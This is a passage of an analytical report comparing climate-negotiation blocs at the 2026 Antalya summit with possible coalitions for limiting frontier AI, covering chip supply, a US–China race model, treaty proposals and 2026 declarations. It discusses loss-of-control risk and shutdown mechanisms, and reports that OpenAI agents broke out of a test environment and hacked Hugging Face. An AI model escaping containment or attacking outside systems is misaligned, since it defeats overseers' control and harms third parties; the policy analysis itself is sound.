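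### Antalya, 2026: the exposed countries use their veto

Türkiye hosted the next summit, in Antalya, and its environment minister, Murat Kurum, presided. In an unusual arrangement, Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, ran the negotiations. Neither country was eager to discuss fossil fuels. The researchers Jacqueline Peel and Kathryn Bowen note in an analysis on allAfrica (2026) that Türkiye's president used his opening speech to announce two large new oilfields, and that Australia's prime minister did not promise to stop approving coal and gas projects.

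The hosts wanted a "cover decision", a general political statement that accompanies a summit's more technical decisions, which they called the Antalya Pact. The first draft mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels, but later drafts did not, according to an Inter Press Service report on allAfrica (2026). The final draft referred to the Dubai agreement without naming its subject.

The hosts offered a goal on electrification instead of one on fossil fuels. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) describes the target as raising electricity's share of the world's final energy use from a little over 20% to 35% by 2035. An earlier draft tied this goal to the growth of renewable energy, but the final draft did not. It also called for carbon capture, a technology the fossil-fuel industry favours, on the scale of a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Saudi Arabia seemed willing to accept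 the package.

Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, told the closing session that the EU would not endorse a decision "that does not even mention fossil fuels" (The New Indian Express' *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026)). Panama and the Marshall Islands also refused. Mohammad Ayoub of Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, defended carbon capture and said that climate change "requires all solutions on the table". A late proposal that referred indirectly to phasing out fossil fuels did not win over the objectors. Kurum closed the summit on 22 November, more than 49 hours late, and Bowen blamed "unbridgeable red lines" (Al-Monitor's *Climate talks collapse in chaotic end to COP31* (2026)).

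Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026) reports that at least 32 countries rejected the text. The EU's 27 members and the UK presumably make up 28 of them. The other four would be Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize, the remaining objectors named by Peel and Kathryn Bowen. All four except Panama are AOSIS members, and none is an LDC.

The four-country model didn't predict this, because in the model the pusher is better off with even a weak deal than with none. The Antalya Pact was different because the objectors lost little by rejecting it. The Dubai agreement remains in force, and a new text that avoided its main phrase might have weakened it. Governments also adopted many separate decisions at Antalya, including a three-year extension of their work on helping workers and communities through the energy transition, so the summit was not the complete collapse that many newspapers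 described.

### Who was to blame?

Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), published the day after the summit, reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected the pact, which contained no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. It also reports that many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on finance, including a failure to decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation.

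Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, blames the EU. Its article *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) says that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. It adds that many developing countries were willing to adopt the pact, although they found it weak on finance and thought it already favoured the EU's priorities.

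The two accounts agree that the EU and a few climate-vulnerable countries refused a text that many others would have accepted, but they differ over whether the refusal was reasonable. Saudi Arabia and its allies had also refused to compromise, but earlier, while the hosts were still drafting, so they did not need to object at the end. An account that starts with the final session will make the EU look like the only obstacle.

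The number of countries that supported the roadmap is harder to settle. Inter Press Service reports that more than 130 countries wanted to reaffirm the Dubai agreement. Chatterjee and Kung write that the EU claimed 130 supporters for the roadmap, and that the claim "fell flat" because groups with more than 100 members between them did not support it. There are only 198 parties, so 130 supporters and more than 100 non-supporters can't both be correct counts on the same question. The counts may reflect different questions, since a government could be happy to repeat the Dubai sentence but oppose a plan for carrying it out. A group's position also hides disagreement among its members, and Chatterjee and Kung's total includes some blocs whose members they place on both sides.

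A few members of AOSIS and the LDC Group reportedly joined the EU in telling the hosts that they would reject any outcome without the roadmap. Other members of the two blocs joined the LMDC and the Arab Group in asking the hosts to leave out anything that lacked consensus. At a later meeting, countries from both blocs warned against signals that would hurt their economies. One negotiator called the EU hypocritical for buying African gas while demanding an end to fossil fuels.

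These details come from unnamed sources, and the organisation has a side in the dispute. But the public record confirms a split in AOSIS, at least over tactics. EcoPortal's *Los estados insulares dan por insuficiente el texto de la COP31* (2026) reports that AOSIS said the text did not guarantee its members' survival. Yet if the count of 32 is close to complete, only a few of its 39 members rejected the pact. The only evidence of a split in the LDC Group comes from Chatterjee and Kung.

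Lost export income could explain some of these divisions, because Guyana, Senegal and Mozambique all sell oil or gas. However, Chatterjee and Kung's account of the meetings doesn't identify which AOSIS and LDC members opposed the roadmap. Some may have had no oil or gas to sell but preferred a weak pact to none, as the Maldives did at Copenhagen when Tuvalu refused the Accord.

Exposure to climate damage had grown, or at least governments had more reason to notice it. The summit followed a year of disasters from Europe to Nepal, and the draft pact would have had governments acknowledge that warming will pass 1.5°C within years. With energy prices high, the EU, which imports most of its oil and gas, would save money by using less, while exporters had even more income to lose.

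Critics accused Europe of being reluctant to provide finance, which would have cost the EU money. *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31* (Paul, 2026) reports that governments could not even agree on the baseline for tripling adaptation funds. The EU, the exporters and many of the poorer countries each pressed hardest for measures that other countries would pay for, though the poorer countries had much stronger justification.

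### Do BASIC and the Umbrella Group still act as blocs?

BASIC still acts together on trade. In 2024, on behalf of all four members, China asked for the Baku summit to discuss trade measures such as the EU's charge on carbon-intensive imports. The four had opposed such border taxes in their 2009 Beijing draft. The charge affects exporters in all four countries, however much their costs of cutting emissions differ.

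The BASIC countries don't act together on fossil fuels. Brazil wrote the roadmap and launched it at Antalya, outside the formal talks. India supported it there, but the LMDC, to which India and China belong, opposed putting it in the pact. India's two positions are compatible because a voluntary document commits it to nothing, but BASIC could hardly have defended both. Chatterjee and Kung name the LMDC, the Arab Group and the African Group as the leaders of developing countries' push at Antalya to get the hosts to release the drafts.

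The Umbrella Group is even looser. Its members had already split over Kyoto's second round of targets, which Australia, Norway, Iceland, Ukraine and Kazakhstan accepted and Japan, Canada, New Zealand and Russia did not. The group could still take a common position in 2023, when Bowen, speaking for it at Dubai, rejected a draft that he considered too weak on fossil fuels. Three years later the UK, a member, rejected the pact that Bowen had negotiated. As chair, he had to look for consensus and was not speaking for Australia, so the contrast is weak evidence about Australian policy. But the bloc has lost the common aim it had in 1998, and its largest member is about to leave the convention. It now seems to be a forum for consultation, whose members make joint statements when they happen to agree.

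### What keeps a bloc together?

A bloc can outlast a split over costs if its members still want something that none of them would have to pay for. The G77's members disagreed about emissions throughout this period, but at the 2022 Sharm el-Sheikh summit they jointly demanded a fund for countries that suffer climate damage. Rich countries had resisted the idea for decades, but agreed to it during the two-week summit. China, Saudi Arabia and Tuvalu could all support the demand because they expected rich countries to pay into the fund.

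Official benefits also help hold AOSIS and the LDC group together. Small islands have reserved seats on UN climate bodies, and the LDCs have their own fund and paid travel to the talks. A member that walked out over fossil fuels would lose its say in how the bloc uses these benefits. BASIC and the Umbrella Group offer no similar benefits. Neither does the High Ambition Coalition, which depends on what its members' current governments want. The United States, for example, joined it under one president and left the Paris Agreement under the next.

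The blocs that survived also let their members disagree. AOSIS never made a group submission on forests, and no member had to leave over the issue. Countries can take a disputed subject to another forum instead. In April 2026, Colombia and the Netherlands held a conference on moving away from fossil fuels in Santa Marta, Colombia, and 57 countries attended. Tuvalu, a member of both AOSIS and the LDC Group, will host the next one with Ireland.

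## Which coalitions could unequal costs produce in talks on limiting frontier AI?

Governments could negotiate an international cap, a pause or a conditional halt on developing more capable frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Unequal costs could divide these governments into four groups. The United States and China would each worry about stopping while the other continued. Countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines would want to protect their sales. Other rich countries would want a say over a technology they don't control, and poorer countries would want affordable access to it.

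### Where are the chips and the developers?

Developers train frontier models on very large numbers of specialised chips, so a country's share of the world's AI computing power roughly indicates how much it would lose from a limit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so.

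Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the leading frontier developers, all of them American or owned by American companies. Its unit of measurement is one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million |
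| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million |

These are median estimates, and some are very uncertain. DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

China's developers are the closest competitors to America's. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The gap in revenue is much wider. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. China also depends on foreign chips, and smuggled chips may have provided about a third of its computing power by the end of 2025.

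### What would each country give up?

The United States has the most to lose. Its developers would forgo the revenue they expect from better models, and investors could lose much of what they have spent on data centres. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept that the United States would give up its lead under the treaty they propose, and that the treaty would hurt industry and financial markets. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Superintelligence means AI much more capable than people at every cognitive task.

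China has less revenue to lose from a cap on new models, but the cap could keep it in second place. The cap could also spare China a race in which it has about a seventh of its rival's computing power.

Chip suppliers would lose orders under limits on frontier AI. South Korea exported $62.98 billion of semiconductors in November 2026, 51.8% of all its exports (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*), and exports account for about half of its economy (Xinhua, *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom*, 2026). Taiwan's government expects growth of 13.28% in 2026, the fastest in almost half a century, which News.at's *Taiwans Wirtschaft wächst durch KI-Boom um über 13 Prozent* (2026) attributes to demand for AI. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and Japan supplies other chipmaking equipment and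 materials.

How much these countries would lose depends on how the limit treated existing models. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training, and the other half to run models for its users. A ban on training larger models would remove much of the demand for chips for research and training. If people could still use existing models, developers would keep buying chips to run them.

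Countries that use AI but don't develop it would lose future benefits, such as better medicines or faster growth. Nobody can measure these benefits yet, but they might matter most where skilled workers are scarce, since a country with few doctors has more to gain from a better medical model than one with many. In the short term, the price of today's models may matter more to poorer countries than the next advance. Jane Munga's article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes African developers' choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency.

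### Who is exposed to which risks?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies three dangers in a race between the United States and China: one country could overtake the other, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of AI altogether. Loss of control would endanger everyone, including people in countries that had never trained a model. Location would offer no protection, whereas rising seas threaten Tuvalu far more than Switzerland.

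The other risks fall less evenly on countries, and the clearest example is domination by whoever wins the race to superintelligence. An essay by Forethought, a research organisation, describes a scenario in which the United States produces 99% of the world's economic output after its companies develop superintelligence. Britain, Japan and South Korea could then do little to resist American demands. The United States has less reason than any other country to fear domination, though it could still lose the race.

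Misuse falls between the two extremes. An engineered virus could spread everywhere, but it would kill more people in countries with weak health systems. Job losses would depend on the kinds of work a country's people do. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) warns that low-income countries have been moving workers into skilled digital jobs, the kind AI seems likely to disrupt most.

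These exposures are harder to estimate than the harm from warming. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI outperforms people at all tasks, while a majority put the chance lower. A government's estimate of its exposure to loss of control therefore depends heavily on whom it believes, and could change as quickly as West Germany's view of its forests did.

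### A map of costs and exposure

Loss of control would threaten every country, so the table sorts countries by their exposure to risks that fall unevenly, mainly domination and job loss. The placements are the author's inference from the evidence above, and nobody has measured them.

| | Lower exposure to uneven risks | Higher exposure to uneven risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower cost of a limit** | Low-income countries with few digital jobs | Britain, Canada, Germany, Brazil; India and the Philippines, which sell digital services |
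| **Higher cost of a limit** | United States | China, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan |

In Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's terms, the United States would be a dragger, countries such as Canada would be pushers, and China and the chip suppliers would be intermediates.

Countries of the same type won't necessarily work together. China and Taiwan share a cell in the table but are among the least likely partners. Britain's place is debatable because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The United States would move to the right of the table if its government came to see loss of control as a serious danger, because Americans would be as exposed to it as anyone else.

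### Four possible coalitions

The United States and China could strike a bargain, as Obama and the BASIC leaders did at Copenhagen, and then press other countries to accept it, but they would probably not negotiate as a single bloc. Both would want to stop a third country from catching up while they limited their own development. They would disagree mainly over the size of the American lead, because a cap might preserve it and China might want to shrink it before agreeing to one.

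The chip suppliers all want to keep their orders, and could jointly ask for limits to be phased in gradually or for compensation. But their political ties and customers differ. Taiwan relies on American support against China, and the Netherlands belongs to the EU. South Korea sells heavily to both China and the United States, with exports of $30.62 billion to China and $26.22 billion to the United States in November (The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026)).

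The suppliers may therefore organise around a single rule, much as the Umbrella Group first organised around emissions trading. A guarantee that companies could keep buying chips to run existing models would suit all four suppliers, as well as American cloud companies and poorer countries that want cheap access.

Middle powers have economic or diplomatic weight but can't match the United States or China in frontier AI. They might demand a share in oversight, and could ask for inspections, seats on whatever body set the limits, and guarantees against domination. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that they can preserve real choice by acting together. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, favours small partnerships whose members have complementary strengths.

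But middle powers have alternatives to joining a group. Chatham House, a British think tank, lists four strategies for them: specialise, align, share or hedge. Only sharing clearly requires a coalition of middle powers. The United Arab Emirates has aligned itself with the United States and was the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme to build AI data centres. A country that has made such a deal has a reason to oppose limits that would reduce the deal's value.

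Poorer countries would probably ask for computing power, training and low prices, with richer countries paying. Similar requests held the G77 together in the climate talks when emissions divided it. China has championed poorer countries in the G77 and could do so here by offering inexpensive models that anyone can download. It would then be negotiating limits with the United States while leading a coalition that wanted wider access, and these roles could conflict if the limits also covered sharing models.

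### Where the climate pattern breaks

The most important difference from climate policy is that a country's losses from limiting AI depend on what its rivals do. Replacing a coal power station costs a country roughly the same whether or not its rivals replace theirs, except in industries that compete abroad. For AI, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The United States would have lost its lead, and the danger would remain. If China paused as well, the United States would lose future benefits but could keep its position.

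A country can't decide how strict a limit it wants until it knows who else will comply. Two countries competing in AI could hardly accept wording on outside checks as vague as the Copenhagen compromise, because each would need to know that the other had really stopped.

Partial participation also helps much less with AI than with climate. Warming slows when three quarters of countries cut their emissions, but if one developer loses control of a superintelligence, the restraint of all the others may achieve nothing. Countries pushing for limits would hardly reduce the danger they face by stopping their own training of frontier models, since few of them train any.

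A few countries, some of them small, control key steps in making the chips that frontier AI needs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The Netherlands could halt sales of chipmaking machines that no other country makes, whereas the small island states have no comparable control over emissions.

Governments would also need to tighten AI limits regularly. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods have reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train could be matched with about 4 × 10²² three years later. A cap on computation would therefore let capabilities keep rising unless governments lowered it or restricted research too. Either step would require countries to give up more to stay in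 the agreement.

### A model of two rivals

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. What a state loses by pausing depends on its rival, and four variables determine which choice is better for it.

- The capability gap, Δ, measures how far one state is ahead. At zero they are even.
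- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states. If C is 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe victory is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, covers doubts about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead helps.

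Roussel and colleagues assume that a racing state has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. They chose this figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely, so it is a judgement. They also assume that a state that pauses takes maximum precautions and has no risk of causing a catastrophe, but moves more slowly.

A state's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−lead/σ)), and its lead grows by 0.15 if it races while its rival pauses. When two evenly matched states both race or both pause, each wins half the time. If only one races and σ is 0.1, the racer wins 82% of the time.

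The table gives one state's average payoff when the two are even, W is 1, σ is 0.1 and C is 3.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| **Race** | 0.33 | −0.03 |

A state that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time, and each victory is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3, or 0.40 on average, which gives the 0.33. Pausing is better than racing by 0.17 if the rival pauses, but worse by 0.16 if the rival races. If both states pause or both race, neither would want to change its choice alone. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust, because the result depends on what each side expects of the other.

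There are three other outcomes. In Preemption, both states race because a catastrophe seems mild compared with losing. In Safe Harmony, both pause because a catastrophe seems too bad to risk. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The thresholds between these outcomes come from two formulas. Let q be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state should pause too when

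C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

If its rival races, it should pause only when

C ≥ (0.85W ÷ 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1

For two even states, q is 0.5 and the formulas give these results.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pause if the rival pauses, when C is at least | Pause even if the rival races, when C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
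| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Both states race below the first threshold and pause above the second. Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on trust. A pause is easier to agree on when there is more uncertainty about the technology or the winner's prize is smaller. A treaty that guaranteed the loser's security or shared the benefits would reduce that prize, so it could help even if nobody's view of the danger changed.

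The result changes if one state is ahead. With a lead of 0.2, W at 1 and σ at 0.1, both states race when C is below about 1.4 and both pause when it is above about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races. The follower therefore needs more persuading to pause than the leader does, although the United States has more revenue at stake than China. The lead in the model has no real-world unit, so we can't tell from a seven-month lead which outcome applies to the two countries.

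The threshold of 1.6, which looks easy to meet if a catastrophe means human extinction, depends on the government believing the 15% figure. If it put the risk at 1% and still thought racing gave the same speed advantage, the threshold would rise to about 38. Disagreement about the probability of a catastrophe may therefore be a bigger obstacle than disagreement about how bad it would be.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing opinion polls, researchers' statements and official safety institutes created since 2023, but they accept that competition still dominates. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but they think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

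The model is less informative about the costs of a pause. If both states pause, one still wins eventually and gets the same payoff as from an immediate safe victory, so delay carries no penalty. The model also leaves out chip suppliers and other countries waiting for better medicines. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more competitors would make a pause harder to sustain. They also note that leaders facing elections may act against their country's long-term interest.

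### Should the United States and China lead?

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by an executive council. Its first members would be the United States and China, the two countries that could do the most to stop the race, and other countries with power over AI development could join later. The agreement would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

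The ban would be strict by 2025 standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the limit. People could still use existing models. Members would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. Governments would also search for existing chips, track new ones and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft permits sanctions against violators and, if other methods fail, narrow cyber or military operations.

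One objection is that neither leading country would agree, because each would give up a chance of victory and let its main rival inspect its most sensitive facilities. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025, but argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade leaders who understood it. They also suggest starting with transparency and other easier steps, then moving to a ban as political support grows.

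MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) gives examples of enemies that joined forces against a greater threat. Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union in the Second World War, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. These examples make cooperation between rivals believable, but those alliances formed after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union and Japan had invaded China. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and some officials see it as a prize. MIRI acknowledges that critics could call the threat unclear, but expects it to become clearer in time.

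Even if the two leaders agreed, developers elsewhere might carry on. Scher and colleagues think the next closest country would probably catch up within a couple of years. MIRI replies that outsiders couldn't get enough chips. American companies design most of the chips, TSMC makes almost all of them, and South Korean and American firms dominate the market for the advanced memory the chips need. Members of the agreement would withhold chips from outsiders and offer poorer countries computing power, technical help and a share of the monitoring costs. This reply is fairly convincing as long as frontier AI needs scarce chips, but every improvement in training methods weakens it.

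The two leaders would also have to agree on how a member could leave. MIRI's draft would require a withdrawing member to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. Finke recommends four months' notice, because developers have built a frontier data centre in about that time, and members would need to stay ahead if an outsider started one. A long exit period protects the members that stay but makes joining riskier for a government that distrusts its rival.

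### Could the middle powers start without them?

Under another proposal, middle powers would form a coalition first and use trade to draw in the countries leading in AI. Members would stop exporting AI chips, chipmaking equipment and related software to non-members, and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a country outside the agreement pursued increasingly dangerous research, members would respond with sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right to self-defence.

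The agreement would take effect only once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. The EU and India together would probably meet both conditions, and would bring in ASML, which is based in the Netherlands. As more countries joined, the disadvantages of staying out would grow. The United States or China might eventually prefer joining to being isolated while its rival joined.

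The two plans are compatible, since the middle powers could adopt MIRI's rules on chips and training. But MIRI's plan depends on the countries with the most to lose acting first, while the middle-power plan depends on those with the most reason to fear domination. The middle-power plan also replaces the payments that a pusher might offer a dragger with penalties, which rich middle powers, unlike small island states, could impose.

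However, the bloc might split before it had any effect. The United States could offer one member access to its best models, or threaten another's security. Forethought recommends that middle powers use their control over chips to bargain for such access, and that they threaten to turn towards China if refused. It expects the United States might refuse a pause if the risk of losing control of AI seemed low. A country that followed this advice would have a reason to keep the race going, because its chips would be worth less without it.

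Retaliation by both the United States and China could be devastating for a supplier like South Korea, which sold them about 47% of its exports in November. The coalition's minimum size is meant to reduce this risk, since no member would have to impose restrictions until enough others had joined. Members would also apply each penalty together, so the leaders couldn't easily punish one country alone. But South Korea would still lose far more than Canada from the same embargo, so the coalition would probably have to compensate it.

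Trade pressure also has to come early because, as the proposal acknowledges, even complete isolation might not stop a government that thought superintelligence was close and would bring it total victory. The coalition would then have to back down or use force, and its members would face the risk of war that Rendall and colleagues associate with the race itself.

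## Which groupings on AI have states formed so far, and do they follow costs?

States have issued several joint declarations on AI since late 2025, but no governments are negotiating a treaty to limit frontier AI. The signatories have not become negotiating blocs like AOSIS and BASIC, which defend common positions in continuing talks. The AI groupings have no such talks to prepare for and no shared negotiating mandate. Their membership still gives some evidence about which governments want tighter control, but costs only partly predict who signs.

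| Grouping | Started by | States | Main aim | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | United States, December 2025 | 14 in May 2026 | Secure supply chains for AI | China, France, Germany |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Finland and Norway, 21 September 2026 | 20 at launch, plus the European Commission | Mandatory testing and possibly a new international institution | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India |
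| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | France, 9 November 2026 | 6 at first, 9 a day later | Shared testing methods, shutdown mechanisms and incident alerts | United States, China |
| San Francisco Declaration | United States, November 2026 | 10 | Joint protection of AI technology and infrastructure | China |

### What did AI companies propose in September 2026?

Governments were partly responding to the companies. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's scientific panel on AI described the incident as the General Assembly opened in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

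By then large developers were themselves asking for restraint. They had signed an appeal for state regulation in the summer, as Knudsen (2026) reported in *KI-gigantene vil trekke i bremsene* ("The AI giants want to apply the brakes"). In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) treats as a proposal to slow AI development.

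Some of these leaders took their requests to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what they asked for:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and keep them safe. He also wanted common standards for measuring risks and a fast system for reporting incidents.
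- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for ways to verify states' commitments, and for common tests for misuse and loss of control.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face worried more about a few companies and countries controlling powerful AI. He wanted more open-source tools and suggested making companies share full records of what their agents do.

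Altman's condition would in effect require a company to stop if it lacked the evidence. That requirement would mean little unless someone other than the company judged the evidence. None of these requests was for a fixed cap on computing power, which MIRI proposes.

The companies asking for a slowdown have much to lose, but a rule that binds them all would leave each company's position roughly intact, whereas a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Similarly, in the model of two rival states, pausing is worthwhile for one side only if the other also pauses, across a wide range of values. Leading companies might also benefit from rules that newcomers could not afford to follow.

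### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their appeal on 21 September, two days before the Security Council meeting. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a Finnish presidential press release, reports 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. They included both Finland's president and its prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission.

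*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region obtain expertise. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

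The third demand comes closest to a limit, but a government could support it without agreeing to stop anything. The text does not say where the thresholds would be or what states would do after they met.

The signatories do not match any climate bloc. They include eight EU members, five of the Umbrella Group's eleven members (Australia, Canada, Iceland, Kazakhstan and Norway), South Africa from BASIC and Singapore from AOSIS. Bahrain, Kenya, Moldova, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates also signed. None of the signatories belongs to the LDC Group.

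*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent from the Call. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had just said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, so its absence was not a sign of indifference. The Call remained open for other leaders to endorse.

### The November declaration in Paris

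President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris Call on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the first signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four civil society organisations. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the list but omits one company, Japan's Sakana AI.

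The declaration commits its signatories to work on a common framework for testing frontier models and to publish results that are not sensitive. Developers promise to create mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories commit to sharing information about serious incidents.

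The declaration is softer on testing than the earlier Finnish and Norwegian appeal, which would make testing mandatory, and it does not propose a new international institution. Its wording on verification also varies between versions. The host's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version both list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version does not. This difference may be only a drafting slip.

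Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the declaration as too weak. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. Google and Meta, which both train frontier models, did not sign either.

A separate French declaration on protecting children from AI drew much wider support, with dozens of signatories according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). Protecting children is widely popular, and it threatens fewer countries' plans for their own AI industries than rules on frontier models would.

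Britain, France and Japan stayed out of the September appeal at its launch but signed the softer text in November. Each has more to lose from strict rules than most of the September signatories, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, Mistral AI in Paris and Sakana AI in Tokyo. Their choices therefore fit a cost explanation, though France may have preferred to promote its own text. Britain's position had also moved since February 2025, when it joined the United States in refusing to sign a broader declaration on inclusive AI, also in Paris, that about 60 countries supported, including China and India.

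### Pax Silica and the San Francisco pact

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to organise the countries that supply what AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips. The *Pax Silica Declaration* refers to mutual prosperity and economic security. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, put it more bluntly in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, presenting the initiative as part of a plan to win the AI race. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes it as a coalition for competing with China.

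Accounts of Pax Silica's founding members differ. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists nine, including the Netherlands, and describes Taiwan, Canada and the European Union as guests. The Norwegian Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries' *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) lists 14 members as of May 2026, without the Netherlands: Australia, Finland, India, Israel, Japan, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States.

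In mid-November, shortly before a meeting between President Trump and China's Xi Jinping, ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that they agreed to treat the protection of AI supply chains as a shared task. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, relaying the Financial Times, the signatories will identify infrastructure vulnerable to Chinese interference and coordinate its protection. They will also guard more closely against illegal transfers of AI technology that could give other states a military or intelligence advantage.

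That report names only nine signatories: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later.

The pact does not limit how capable its members' models can become, but a group that can keep advanced chips from China has one of the tools a treaty on such limits would need. American officials built the group to stay ahead, so they would probably use that tool for a treaty only if Washington first decided it wanted one.

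### China's initiatives

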